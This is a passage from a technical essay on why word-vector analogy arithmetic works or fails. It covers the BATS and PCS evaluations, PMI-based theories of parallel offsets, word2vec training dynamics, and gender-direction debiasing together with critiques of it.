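The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4% on the Google questions but only 28.5% on BATS. Inflections were the easiest type. Only three of the ten word-formation relations reached 20%, although adding "-less" or "re-" seems as regular as adding a plural "s". BATS accepts several answers where appropriate, so synonyms don't explain the low score. Some questions still have no clear answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to what?", for which "den", "savanna" and "zoo" are all defensible.

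Rogers and colleagues found that, with both GloVe and word2vec, accuracy fell as the distance between $b$ and $b^*$ grew. They saw this as a basic limit, because a word takes part in hundreds of relations and its vector can't be close to that of every related word.

The result depended on the example pair as well as on distance. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" with ten example pairs, each of which adds "re-" to a verb. Only "apply" and "reapply" produced "remarry". Among the nine pairs that failed, "appear" and "reappear" gave "marries", "adjust" and "readjust" gave "marrying", and "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the differences must come from the example offsets.

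The vectors may still contain the information when an analogy fails. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) compared 3CosAdd with two methods that learn from many examples of a relation. The simpler one, 3CosAvg, averages the offsets of the example pairs. The other, LRCos, trains a linear classifier to recognise the kind of word the answer should be. For "king", the positive examples are words such as "sister" and "wife", and the negative examples are their male counterparts and random words. LRCos then multiplies each candidate's probability of belonging to this class by its cosine with "king". The scores below are for skip-gram vectors on BATS, in per cent.

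| Method | Inflections | Word formation | Facts | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | 61.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 9.1 |
| 3CosAvg | 69.8 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| LRCos | 87.2 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 15.4 |

On word-formation questions, LRCos got four times as many right as 3CosAdd. The extra examples alone can't explain this, because 3CosAvg used the same pairs and scored only four points higher than 3CosAdd. For LRCos to work, the words of the target class must lie on one side of a boundary and the right word must be close to $b$, but the offsets don't have to be equal. LRCos scored just as well when Rogers and colleagues allowed the premise words as answers. It did poorly on dictionary relations, probably because synonyms don't form a class of their own.

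LRCos's classifier is linear, so its success is evidence that some word classes differ along a direction. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis even where the arithmetic fails. If all nouns in "-ness" lie further along some direction than other words, a linear classifier can learn that direction, even though the steps from "mad" to "madness" and from "same" to "sameness" differ in length and in many other respects.

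### Measuring parallel offsets directly

By 2020 critics had shown that the benchmark was unreliable, but this left open whether word vectors had parallel offsets or not. Fournier and colleagues set out to separate these questions. They began by splitting the score of the expected answer into three terms. Since $b^*$ equals $b+o_b$, and leaving vector lengths aside,

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^*=b\cdot b^*+o_a\cdot o_b+o_a\cdot b$$

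The term $b\cdot b^*$ measures how similar "king" and "queen" are. $o_a\cdot o_b$ measures how well the offsets line up, which is what the test was meant to assess. $o_a\cdot b$ doesn't involve the answer, so it can't raise "queen" above another word in the ranking. Fournier and colleagues calculated the averages for each BATS relation, using Google's word2vec vectors. The similarity between $b$ and $b^*$ was large. The agreement between offsets was almost always smaller, but positive for every relation.

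They then measured that agreement on its own. The offset concentration score, or OCS, is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. For $N$ word pairs with offsets $o_1,\dots,o_N$, comparing every two offsets once,

$$\text{OCS}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(o_i,o_j)$$

It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in random directions.

But a high OCS doesn't prove that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. In an invented example, France is at (0, 1), China at (0, 0), Paris at (10, 0) and Beijing at (10, 1). The correct offsets, (10, −1) and (10, 1), have a cosine of 0.98, but the offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris are both (10, 0), so the wrong pairs are exactly parallel. All four offsets are nearly parallel because each runs from a cluster of countries to a distant cluster of capitals, however the countries and capitals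 are paired. Clusters like these would also produce nearly parallel lines in a two-dimensional plot. Schluter (2018), in *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat*, had already raised concerns about using such plots as evidence for analogies.

The pairing consistency score, or PCS, controls for clusters. Fournier and colleagues kept the first word of each pair in place and shuffled the second words, so that France might go with Beijing. They did this 50 times for each relation and compared the cosines between the true offsets, $\text{sim}(O)$, with those between the shuffled offsets, $\text{sim}(O'_s)$:

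$$\text{PCS}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{s=1}^{50}\text{AUC}\big(\text{sim}(O),\,\text{sim}(O'_s)\big)$$

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a random cosine from the true set is higher than a random one from the shuffled set. A PCS of 0.5 means correct pairs are no more parallel than wrong ones, and 1 means they are always more parallel. These are the results for word2vec.

| Relation type | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
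|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflections, the correct pairs were clearly more parallel than the shuffled ones. But their average cosine was 0.295, an angle of about 73 degrees and well below the 0.5 typically needed for $b^*$ to score higher than $b$. When Fournier and colleagues allowed the premise words as answers, accuracy on inflections fell from 68.6% to 9.9%.

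For factual relations, shuffling the pairs removed only about a seventh of the concentration, so most of the apparent regularity came from clusters and a little came from the correct pairing. GloVe did somewhat better on these relations, with a PCS of 0.623.

The standard test also ranked embeddings misleadingly. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which draws on a general-knowledge database as well as text, answered only 36.0% of the inflection questions correctly under 3CosAdd, far fewer than word2vec. But its PCS for inflections was 0.924, the highest of the six embeddings compared. Fournier and colleagues concluded that researchers should give up the arithmetic test, but that several popular embeddings encode linguistic regularities.

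The evidence for this is stronger than a benchmark score because it includes a control for the main alternative explanation. But PCS measures only how reliably true pairs are more parallel than shuffled ones, not how close the arithmetic comes to the right word. A small but very consistent difference can therefore produce a high score.

### Parallelograms and human judgments

The arithmetic began as a theory of human reasoning, and psychologists returned to it once word vectors made large tests possible. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) asked nearly 500 people to complete about 850 analogies in their own words. The researchers then ranked the whole vocabulary twice, by similarity to the parallelogram's fourth point and by similarity to $b$ alone, and checked where people's answers fell in each ranking.

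The parallelogram predicted people's most common answers relatively well. But over all the answers, similarity to $b$, the shortcut Linzen had used to question the benchmark, did slightly better. Where the two methods ranked a human response differently, similarity to $b$ ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe.

People might choose similar words because that is easier than working out a relation, so Peterson and colleagues also asked other people to rate how alike two relations were. The cosine between offsets matched these ratings well for pairs such as farmer and tractor, but not for synonyms or for opposites such as old and young.

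Human ratings also depended on order. People rated the comparison of "angry:smile" with "exhausted:run" 4.76 out of 7 on average, but only 2.36 when "exhausted:run" came first. Of 500 comparisons, 75 showed a significant effect of order, three times as many as chance would produce. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so no set of fixed word vectors can reproduce this effect under the parallelogram rule.

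In a reply, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) separated producing analogies from judging them. They gave the same problems to six large language models and had people rate the completions. On average, people preferred the answers of five of the six models to human answers, mainly because humans produced more weak ones. The models' advantage was greater where their answers formed better parallelograms in GloVe, and similarity to $b$ didn't explain it.

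Ratings correlated only modestly (0.19) with how parallel the GloVe offsets were, and similarity to $b$ still predicted the full range of answers better. Liu and colleagues also looked for parallelograms in the activations of four of the language models, but these predicted the ratings less well than GloVe's did. A model can apparently produce good analogies without arranging its own word representations in clear parallelograms.

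### How regular the offsets are

The human experiments mainly test whether people reason by parallelogram. The best evidence on whether word vectors contain shared directions is the comparison between true and shuffled pairs. That comparison makes it reasonable to accept that grammatical changes such as singular to plural share a direction, although individual offsets vary widely around it. The evidence is much weaker for facts about the world, since clusters of similar words could largely explain the high scores on capitals. Synonyms and other dictionary relations show little sign of a common offset.

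The test results don't support the literal equation, since the nearest word to king minus man plus woman is normally one of those three words. Benchmark scores also don't justify the strong claim that every concept has a direction. They are compatible with the weak claim that some properties do, and the success of linear classifiers on relations that the arithmetic missed further supports that claim. None of these experiments explains why training on neighbouring words makes any offsets line up. Levy and Goldberg's results with sparse vectors suggest that the alignment comes from the word counts themselves.

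## Why word counts produce parallel offsets

Skip-gram's vectors approximate a table of PMI values, as Levy and Goldberg proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014).

To see why, take a target word $w$ and a context word $c$. In negative sampling, every real pair from the text comes with $k$ random ones. Over a long text, $w$ and $c$ turn up as a real pair in proportion to $p(w,c)$ and as a random pair in proportion to $k\,p(w)\,p(c)$. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore

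$$\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w,c)+k\,p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Skip-gram's estimate is the sigmoid of the dot product $w\cdot c$. The two are equal when

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}-\log k=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Logarithms here and below are natural. In the newswire counts from 1989, "doctors" and "nurses" occur together about 416 times as often as they would by chance. With five random pairs for each real one, real examples of this pair would outnumber random ones by about 83 to 1, so the ideal dot product is log 83, or about 4.4.

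If we stack the target vectors into one matrix and the context vectors into another, multiplying the two gives the table of PMI values, each lowered by log $k$. Finding two smaller matrices whose product is a given table is called factorising it. GloVe explicitly factorises a similar table, of the logarithms of counts.

The match is only approximate. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, explains that an exact factorisation would typically need as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, often more than 100,000, while word vectors have 100 to 1,000. Word2vec also draws its random words from an adjusted frequency distribution, which changes the target slightly.

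How well the vectors perform depends on which approximation a method finds. When Levy and Goldberg compressed the table directly with singular value decomposition, the vectors did at least as well as skip-gram's on word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected that skip-gram did better on analogies because it gives some word pairs more weight than others.

### The ratio condition

PMI turns a statement about offsets into a statement about text. Since PMI(x, king) equals $\log p(x\mid\text{king})/p(x)$, subtracting the same expression for "queen" removes $p(x)$:

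$$\text{PMI}(x,\text{king})-\text{PMI}(x,\text{queen})=\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{king})}{p(x\mid\text{queen})}$$

If the factorisation is exact, the left-hand side also equals the dot product of the context vector for $x$ with the offset king minus queen, because the shift by log $k$ cancels. The offset therefore determines, for every word $x$, how much more often $x$ appears near "king" than near "queen".

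Here are some invented frequencies for three context words.

| Context word | Near king | Near queen | Ratio | Near man | Near woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 3% | 1% | 3 | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| she | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | 0.5% | 2% | 1/4 |
| throne | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |

"Throne" is 80 times as common near "king" as near "man", but it is as common near "king" as near "queen", and as common near "man" as near "woman", so both ratios are 1. If the king-to-queen and man-to-woman ratios agree for every word in the vocabulary, king minus queen and man minus woman have the same dot product with every context vector. The difference between the two offsets is then at right angles to all the context vectors. If those vectors span the space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the offsets are equal. Conversely, equal offsets imply equal ratios.

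Pennington and colleagues proposed this condition in 2014 as the intuition behind GloVe. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved it for skip-gram in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), assuming an exact factorisation and random words drawn according to their frequency.

However, the condition doesn't explain why real text should satisfy it, even roughly. It also doesn't specify how many dimensions the vectors need or how much error an analogy can tolerate. Researchers have proposed several theories to answer these questions, with different assumptions about how words come to occur together.

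### Random walks and uniform words

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora et al., 2016) models text generation with a "discourse" vector that represents the current topic and drifts at random over a sphere. Words are more likely to appear when their vectors point closer to the discourse vector's direction. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately the dot product of their vectors. The even spread also keeps departures from the ratio condition small enough for the arithmetic to work.

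Most objections are to the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite 2017 experiments by Mimno and Thompson showing that skip-gram vectors generally are not. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) adds that if they were, no direction would be stronger than any other. Compressing a real PMI table gives directions of widely differing strengths, and the strongest are related to the meanings that analogies test. The assumption therefore removes some of the structure that a theory of analogies ought to explain.

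In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) defined a paraphrase as a single word that predicts the same surrounding words as a set of words does. For instance, "koruna" might paraphrase "Czech" and "currency" together. They proved that the paraphrase's vector is the sum of the set's vectors if all words are equally common. They acknowledged that real word frequencies are extremely unequal. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) also objected that the proof assumes skip-gram learns conditional probabilities, which it does not do when trained with negative sampling.

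### Pairs that occur together equally often

Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped both of these assumptions and worked from the geometry of a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are equal in length. The squared distance between two word vectors is

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=x\cdot x+y\cdot y-2\,x\cdot y$$

Skip-gram's PMI formula applies to a word vector multiplied by a context vector, so they assumed that each word's context vector is a fixed multiple of its word vector. Every term then becomes a PMI value. If, in addition, every word has the same probability of appearing near another occurrence of itself, the squared distance depends on only one property of the pair:

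$$\text{csPMI}(x,y)=\text{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)=\log\big[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\big]$$

They named this quantity the co-occurrence shifted PMI (csPMI). A higher csPMI means a shorter distance. Their theorem states that the offsets for a relation are exactly equal if and only if three conditions hold. Every pair, such as king and queen or man and woman, must have the same csPMI. For any two pairs, the csPMI of the two first words must equal that of the two second words, and the four words must lie in one plane.

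The theorem predicts that arithmetic works best for relations whose pairs have similar csPMI values. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on the 14 relation types in the Google analogy set, using Wikipedia, and found a correlation of −0.70 between csPMI variance and accuracy. Four of the relations illustrate the range.

| Relation | Mean csPMI | Variance | Median times a pair occurs together | Accuracy |
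|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | −9.8 | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Plural nouns | −11.8 | 0.59 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Past tense | −14.8 | 1.02 | 444 | 65.1% |
| Currencies | −15.9 | 4.01 | 19 | 9.2% |

This supports the theory only moderately. Currency pairs have the highest variance, but they are also the rarest, and skip-gram fits rare pairs less accurately. Rarity could therefore produce much of the correlation. The accuracy figures also come from the standard test, which excludes the premise words, so they don't measure only how parallel the offsets are.

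Allen and Hospedales objected that, in more than two dimensions, four points can have equal opposite sides without forming a parallelogram. A later version of the theorem addresses this by requiring the points to lie in a common plane. But Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, thought this requirement was unlikely to hold in practice because real offsets are so far from parallel.

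### Paraphrases with error terms

Allen and Hospedales kept the idea of paraphrase but dropped the assumption that words are equally common. In their account, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that the pair {queen, man} paraphrases the pair {king, woman}. Where "queen" and "man" appear together, the surrounding words should then have the same distribution as where "king" and "woman" appear together.

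They proved that

$$\text{queen}=\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}+\text{paraphrase error}+\text{dependence error}$$

where each word stands for its column of the PMI table. For a context word $c$, the paraphrase error is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid\text{queen},\text{man})}{p(c\mid\text{king},\text{woman})}$$

The dependence error arises because adding the columns for "queen" and "man" assumes the two words occur independently, which they don't. Adding the columns for "king" and "woman" causes the same kind of error, so the two errors may partly cancel. If skip-gram maps PMI columns to word vectors roughly linearly, the equation also holds for the vectors.

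The equation holds for any four words, provided its probabilities are defined, but it explains an analogy only if the errors are small. To measure the errors, Fournier and Dunbar trained skip-gram vectors and estimated the probabilities on the same 100 million characters of Wikipedia, using a five-word window for both. The roughly linear link held reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the actual vectors and those predicted from PMI.

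The results for paraphrases were worse. Only 16% of the word pairs that the BATS questions required, such as "king" and "woman", appeared in the same window, so the errors were undefined for the rest. Yet the vectors trained on this text scored about as well on BATS as expected.

Where the errors were defined, Fournier and Dunbar compared {king, woman} and its equivalents with about 100 million other word pairs. If paraphrase explained the analogies, the correct pair, such as {queen, man}, should have been among the closest matches, but its average rank ranged from 727,000 to 52 million, depending on the relation. The dependence errors were at least three times the size of the paraphrase error in every relation they could measure.

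In the theory's defence, Allen and Hospedales assumed a text large enough for all the relevant words to occur together, and estimates from such rare events are noisy. But the analogies worked without that much text. Skip-gram trains on pairs of words, so it had almost no direct information about which words surround "king" and "woman" when the two appear together. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation that depends on those three-word statistics.

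### Words as combinations of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues returned to two-word statistics. They describe each word by a list of attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not and female or male, and assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. If $P(i,j)$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, then

$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}=\prod_k P^{(k)}(\alpha_i^k,\alpha_j^k)$$

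Here $\alpha_i^k$ is +1 or −1, depending on the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$. In the simplest case, where both values are equally common, an attribute contributes a factor of $1+s_k$ when the two words agree on it and $1-s_k$ when they differ. The strength $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are only two attributes, and royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender 0.2 (the numbers are invented). "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance would predict. The full table of ratios is:

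| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

We can use each row as a word vector and compare offsets. In the "woman" column, woman minus man is 0.64 but queen minus king is only 0.16. In the "queen" column, it is the other way round. The offsets point in related directions but aren't equal.

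Taking the logarithm of every entry gives the PMI. Queen minus king becomes −0.41, 0.41, −0.41 and 0.41 across the four columns. Woman minus man gives the same four numbers, so the analogy is now exact.

The reason is that a logarithm turns the product of the two factors into a sum. Write $r$ and $f$ for a word's royalty and gender values, and $r'$ and $f'$ for those of the word it occurs with. Then

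$$\text{PMI}=\text{constant}+0.69\,rr'+0.20\,ff'$$

Each word's row is therefore affine in its attributes, meaning that it is a constant plus one fixed pattern multiplied by the word's royalty and another multiplied by its gender. Changing a word from male to female adds the same amount to its row whether or not the word is royal. This holds for any number of attributes of any strength, even when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other.

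Multiplying out the raw ratio leaves an extra term:

$$(1+0.6\,rr')(1+0.2\,ff')=1+0.6\,rr'+0.2\,ff'+0.12\,(rf)(r'f')$$

The product $rf$ is +1 for "man" and "queen" and −1 for "woman" and "king". "King" minus "man" plus "woman" therefore gives −3, while "queen" has +1. This cross term makes the analogy fail for raw ratios.

### How many dimensions to keep

Real word vectors are compressed, so they keep only the strongest parts of the table. In the expanded formula, the parts are a constant with strength 1, royalty with 0.6, gender with 0.2 and the cross term with 0.12. These parts correspond to the table's eigenvectors, and their strengths are proportional to the eigenvalues. We get a word's vector by multiplying its value for each part by the square root of that part's strength. This gives (1, 0.77, 0.45, 0.35) for "queen" and (1, 0.77, −0.45, −0.35) for "king".

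With two dimensions, the vectors contain royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" are identical. A third dimension adds gender, and the analogy becomes exact even for raw ratios. A fourth adds the cross term, which reproduces the table better but breaks the analogy. King minus man plus woman is then (1, 0.77, 0.45, −1.04), which is closer to "king" (1.13) than to "queen" (1.39).

With many attributes, cross terms are harder to leave out. The cross term for two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 has a strength of 0.72, so it enters the vectors before any attribute weaker than 0.72. Taking logarithms removes all the cross terms. In simulations with eight attributes, vectors made from the PMI table completed every analogy once they had eight dimensions, however the strengths were distributed. When the strengths varied widely, vectors made from raw ratios usually failed to complete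 every analogy, however many dimensions they had.

The model satisfies the ratio condition exactly and improves on it by explaining why the ratios are equal and predicting what happens when conditions are imperfect. For example, most combinations of attributes don't correspond to any real word. Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, which allow 4,096 words, then deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise to the remaining counts. The analogies still worked very well. An attribute's direction depends on how all the words that have it differ from all the words that don't, so losing some of them does little harm.

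### Wikipedia and the missing word pairs

Korchinski and colleagues then built vectors from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google questions. Accuracy began to rise at low dimensions, as the model predicts. Vectors based on the logarithm of the ratios were more accurate than those based on the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added. Pennington and colleagues had already seen logarithms help in 2014, so the model accounts for that result rather than predicting it.

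Korchinski and colleagues report that in 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed the direct examples of a relation from the training text, such as "king" occurring with "queen" or "man" with "woman", and that analogies for that relation still worked.

The attribute model explains why. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries. Only 256 of those entries are for two words that differ in gender alone. The direction for gender comes mostly from the other entries, such as how often "queen" and "woman" occur near "actress" or "daughter". Korchinski and colleagues checked this by setting the entries for pairs like "king" and "queen" to zero in the Wikipedia table, and accuracy fell only slightly. Their test changed the table rather than the text, so it is less direct than the 2020 experiment, but the results agree.

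These results also count against csPMI as the cause of parallel offsets. csPMI depends on how often the two words of a pair occur together, and the offsets still appeared without that information.

The model's main weakness is its simplicity. Words such as "bank" have several meanings whose counts are mixed together, and some attributes only apply to certain kinds of word. The exact result also doesn't describe real vectors, since even the offsets of inflected words are far from parallel. If the model is right, other influences on the counts must be large. The Wikipedia tests can't measure how large, because they only score the nearest word.

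### The order in which word2vec learns

So far the theories concern finished vectors. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out how they develop during training. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation, gave each word a single vector for both of its roles, and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. The model then factorises a table that they could analyse exactly. If $R$ is the ratio of how often two words occur together to what chance would predict, the entry for that pair is

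$$\frac{2(R-1)}{R+1}$$

This is close to PMI when $R$ is near 1. For the ratio of 1.28 between "king" and "queen" in the invented table, both are about 0.25. They differ greatly at the extremes. A pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity but an entry of −2 in the new table, and no entry can exceed 2.

Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 10,000 words on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and compared the vectors with direct compressions of several tables.

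| Method | Google questions correct |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Their simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Compressing their table | 66.3% |
| Compressing PMI, with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Compressing PMI | 8.4% |

Ordinary PMI does badly because word pairs that rarely or never occur together have huge negative values, and fitting those values uses up most of the available dimensions. So although word2vec would reach PMI with unlimited dimensions, PMI is a poor guide to what word2vec learns with 200. To limit these negative values, Korchinski and colleagues added a small constant to the Wikipedia ratios before taking logarithms.

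When the vectors start out very small, the simplified model learns the table's components one at a time, strongest first. Each component stays near zero, then grows quickly and levels off at its final size. A component with half the strength takes roughly twice as long to appear. Standard word2vec learned in a similar way, though its components mixed slightly.

On Wikipedia, the first component corresponded to names common in biographies, such as "jones" and "scott". The second concerned government, with words such as "council" and "republic", and the third concerned geography. A component about warfare came tenth in the simplified model and eleventh in word2vec. By the hundredth, the words closest to a component no longer had an obvious theme.

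An offset such as "went" minus "going" combined a few strong components, many of them related to history or change over time, with small amounts of many others. No single component represented just "past tense" or "female". The offsets for different word pairs in the same relation behaved like random vectors with one shared part added to each. As training added components, the shared part first became easier to distinguish from the noise, then harder.

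Accuracy did not always fall when that happened. With more dimensions the words lie further apart, so "Tokyo" can remain the closest word to Japan plus Paris minus France even as the sum moves further from it. A shared direction with a lot of individual variation fits the weak parallelism in real vectors better than an exact parallelogram does.

### What should not be linear

If these theories are right, an offset reflects a regularity in how people use words. A relation should have its own direction only if the contexts of the two words differ in the same way in every pair. Plurals meet this requirement fairly well, since "are" and "many" are more common near most plurals than near their singulars. Synonyms don't, because there is no reason to expect the difference between the contexts of "sofa" and "couch" to recur in another pair of synonyms. Consistent with this, dictionary relations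 showed almost no common offset in BATS.

A relation can also be clear to a reader but lost in the counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example "open is to closed as high is to low". All four words have several meanings, and each word's counts combine them, so the offsets are unlikely to match.

The attribute model has more trouble with facts about the world. If "Paris" combined being French with being a capital city, and "France" combined being French with being a country, the offsets for correct pairs would be equal. Matching capitals with the wrong countries would add the difference between two countries to each offset, making the offsets noticeably less parallel. In real vectors, this shuffling had little effect. The distinction between cities and countries evidently affects the counts in a regular way, but the link between a particular capital and its country is much less regular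 than the model assumes.

By the same reasoning, a direction can contain more than its name suggests. The offset from "man" to "woman" depends on every word that is more common near one than the other. If "nurse" appears more often near "woman" than near "man" in a collection of text, that difference is part of the "gender" direction.

Regular counts can also produce shapes other than straight offsets. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived a circle of months from word counts and also found it in language models.

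All of these theories rely on training that ties the dot product of two vectors to a word count, so their proofs don't cover the recurrent network in which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig first noticed the effect.

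## How directions passed from word vectors into neural network interpretability

In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig claimed that pairs of words that share a relation have roughly equal vector offsets. The linear representation hypothesis concerns single properties, such as gender, and activations deep inside networks that may not process words at all. Several documents written between 2014 and 2022 connect that claim to the hypothesis, and most of them change the claim.

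### From offsets to a gender dimension

Christopher Olah, who later co-wrote the two best-known statements of the hypothesis, discussed word vectors in a July 2014 essay, *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*. Olah noted that the offsets from man to woman, uncle to aunt and king to queen looked alike. English speakers write "she is the aunt" but not "she is the uncle", so Olah suggested that a network that has to distinguish real sentences from corrupted ones needs to represent each word's gender. Olah wrote that, in hindsight, we might expect the network to encode gender consistently, probably with a dimension for it.

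*Visualizing Representations*, a 2015 essay by Olah, separately mentions that directions in an embedding space seem to have meaning and that offsets seem to encode analogies. The first claim is broader. An offset describes how two words differ, but a direction gives every word in the vocabulary a value, including words like "nurse" and "table" that belong to no gender pair. The 2013 tests had scored only words that came in pairs.

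Later retellings went even further. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an online exercise for newcomers to interpretability, describes the 2013 result as words broken down into independent variables, "gender" and "royalty", each with its own direction, although nobody had tested for this independence in 2013.

### Arithmetic on generated faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) applied the idea to images in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their generator turns a list of 100 random numbers into an image. They trained it against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. They cited the king and queen example and asked whether the generator's input vectors had a similar structure.

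They picked out generated pictures of smiling women, women with neutral expressions and men with neutral expressions. They took the input vectors for the smiling women, subtracted those for the neutral women and added those for the neutral men. From the resulting vector, the generator produced a picture of a smiling man. They used the same method to produce a woman with glasses, starting from a man with glasses.

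The results were unstable with one picture per concept but became consistent when the researchers averaged the vectors of three. One picture's vector also determines the hair, lighting and pose, and averaging reduces these accidental differences while keeping what the pictures have in common. Averaging offsets had helped the word2vec team for the same reason.

Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from faces looking left and faces looking right. They used it as a direction rather than a step of fixed length, adding different amounts of it to other faces to rotate them gradually.

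This experiment avoids one weakness of the word test because the generator draws whatever the sum encodes, without searching a vocabulary or excluding the premise words. But the evidence is a few examples that the researchers chose and judged by eye, with no accuracy score. The vectors were also inputs to the network, not activations in its hidden layers.

### A gender direction from ten word pairs

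Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, gave a procedure for computing a gender direction and removing it from the vectors of other words. The paper is best known for its analogies, but this procedure had more influence on the idea of a concept direction.

Benjamin Schmidt had independently tried something similar in *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015), using word vectors trained on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. Schmidt removed a separate dimension for each gender pair and aimed to eliminate gender entirely, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "queen" to stay female while "nurse" became neutral.

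They acknowledged that the offsets of gender pairs are not parallel in practice, because "grandfather" is also a verb (as in grandfathering a regulation), different pairs carry different stereotypes, and word counts are noisy. They therefore combined ten pairs, including she and he, woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John. For each pair, they subtracted the average of the two vectors from each, which leaves two opposite vectors, each half as long as the offset. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the line along which the resulting vectors vary most.

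One line accounted for most of the variation among the ten offsets. When they repeated the calculation with random vectors, no line stood out nearly as much. They took the unit vector $g$ along the line from the ten offsets as the gender direction.

To neutralise a word $w$, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along $g$ and scaled the rest back to length 1:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

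Suppose the gender direction $g$ is (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8, so the gender part of "nurse" is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64). Subtracting it from "nurse" leaves (−0.48, 0.36), and scaling that to length 1 gives (−0.8, 0.6). The new vector's dot product with $g$ is zero.

A further step, equalising, made the vectors in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except along $g$, so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally far from both. Words that are gendered by definition kept their gender. The researchers took 218 of these from dictionary definitions and used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449.

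The direction carried information about words outside the ten pairs. Occupations' positions along the line from "he" to "she" had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped each job was. The effect on each word was small, though. Across 327 occupations, the average cosine with $g$, ignoring sign, was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random vectors with 300 numbers.

Removing the direction reduced the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 from 19% to 6%, according to human raters, and scores on standard tests hardly changed. The answer to "He is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". But the procedure may not have removed all of the bias. "Bookkeeper" had been the second-closest occupation to "softball" as opposed to "football", which the researchers attributed partly to gender, and it was still fourth afterward.

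### Bias that survived the projection

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the altered vectors. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards "he" and the 500 most towards "she", and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups by distance, without telling it which way each word had leaned. The groups still matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words.

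They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The first two rows of this table come from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the last two from Gonen and Goldberg.

| Measure | Original vectors | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top analogies that raters judged stereotyped | 19% | 6% |
| Microsoft analogy questions correct | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Biased words that clustering grouped by gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
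| Biased words that the classifier got right | 98.3% | 88.9% |

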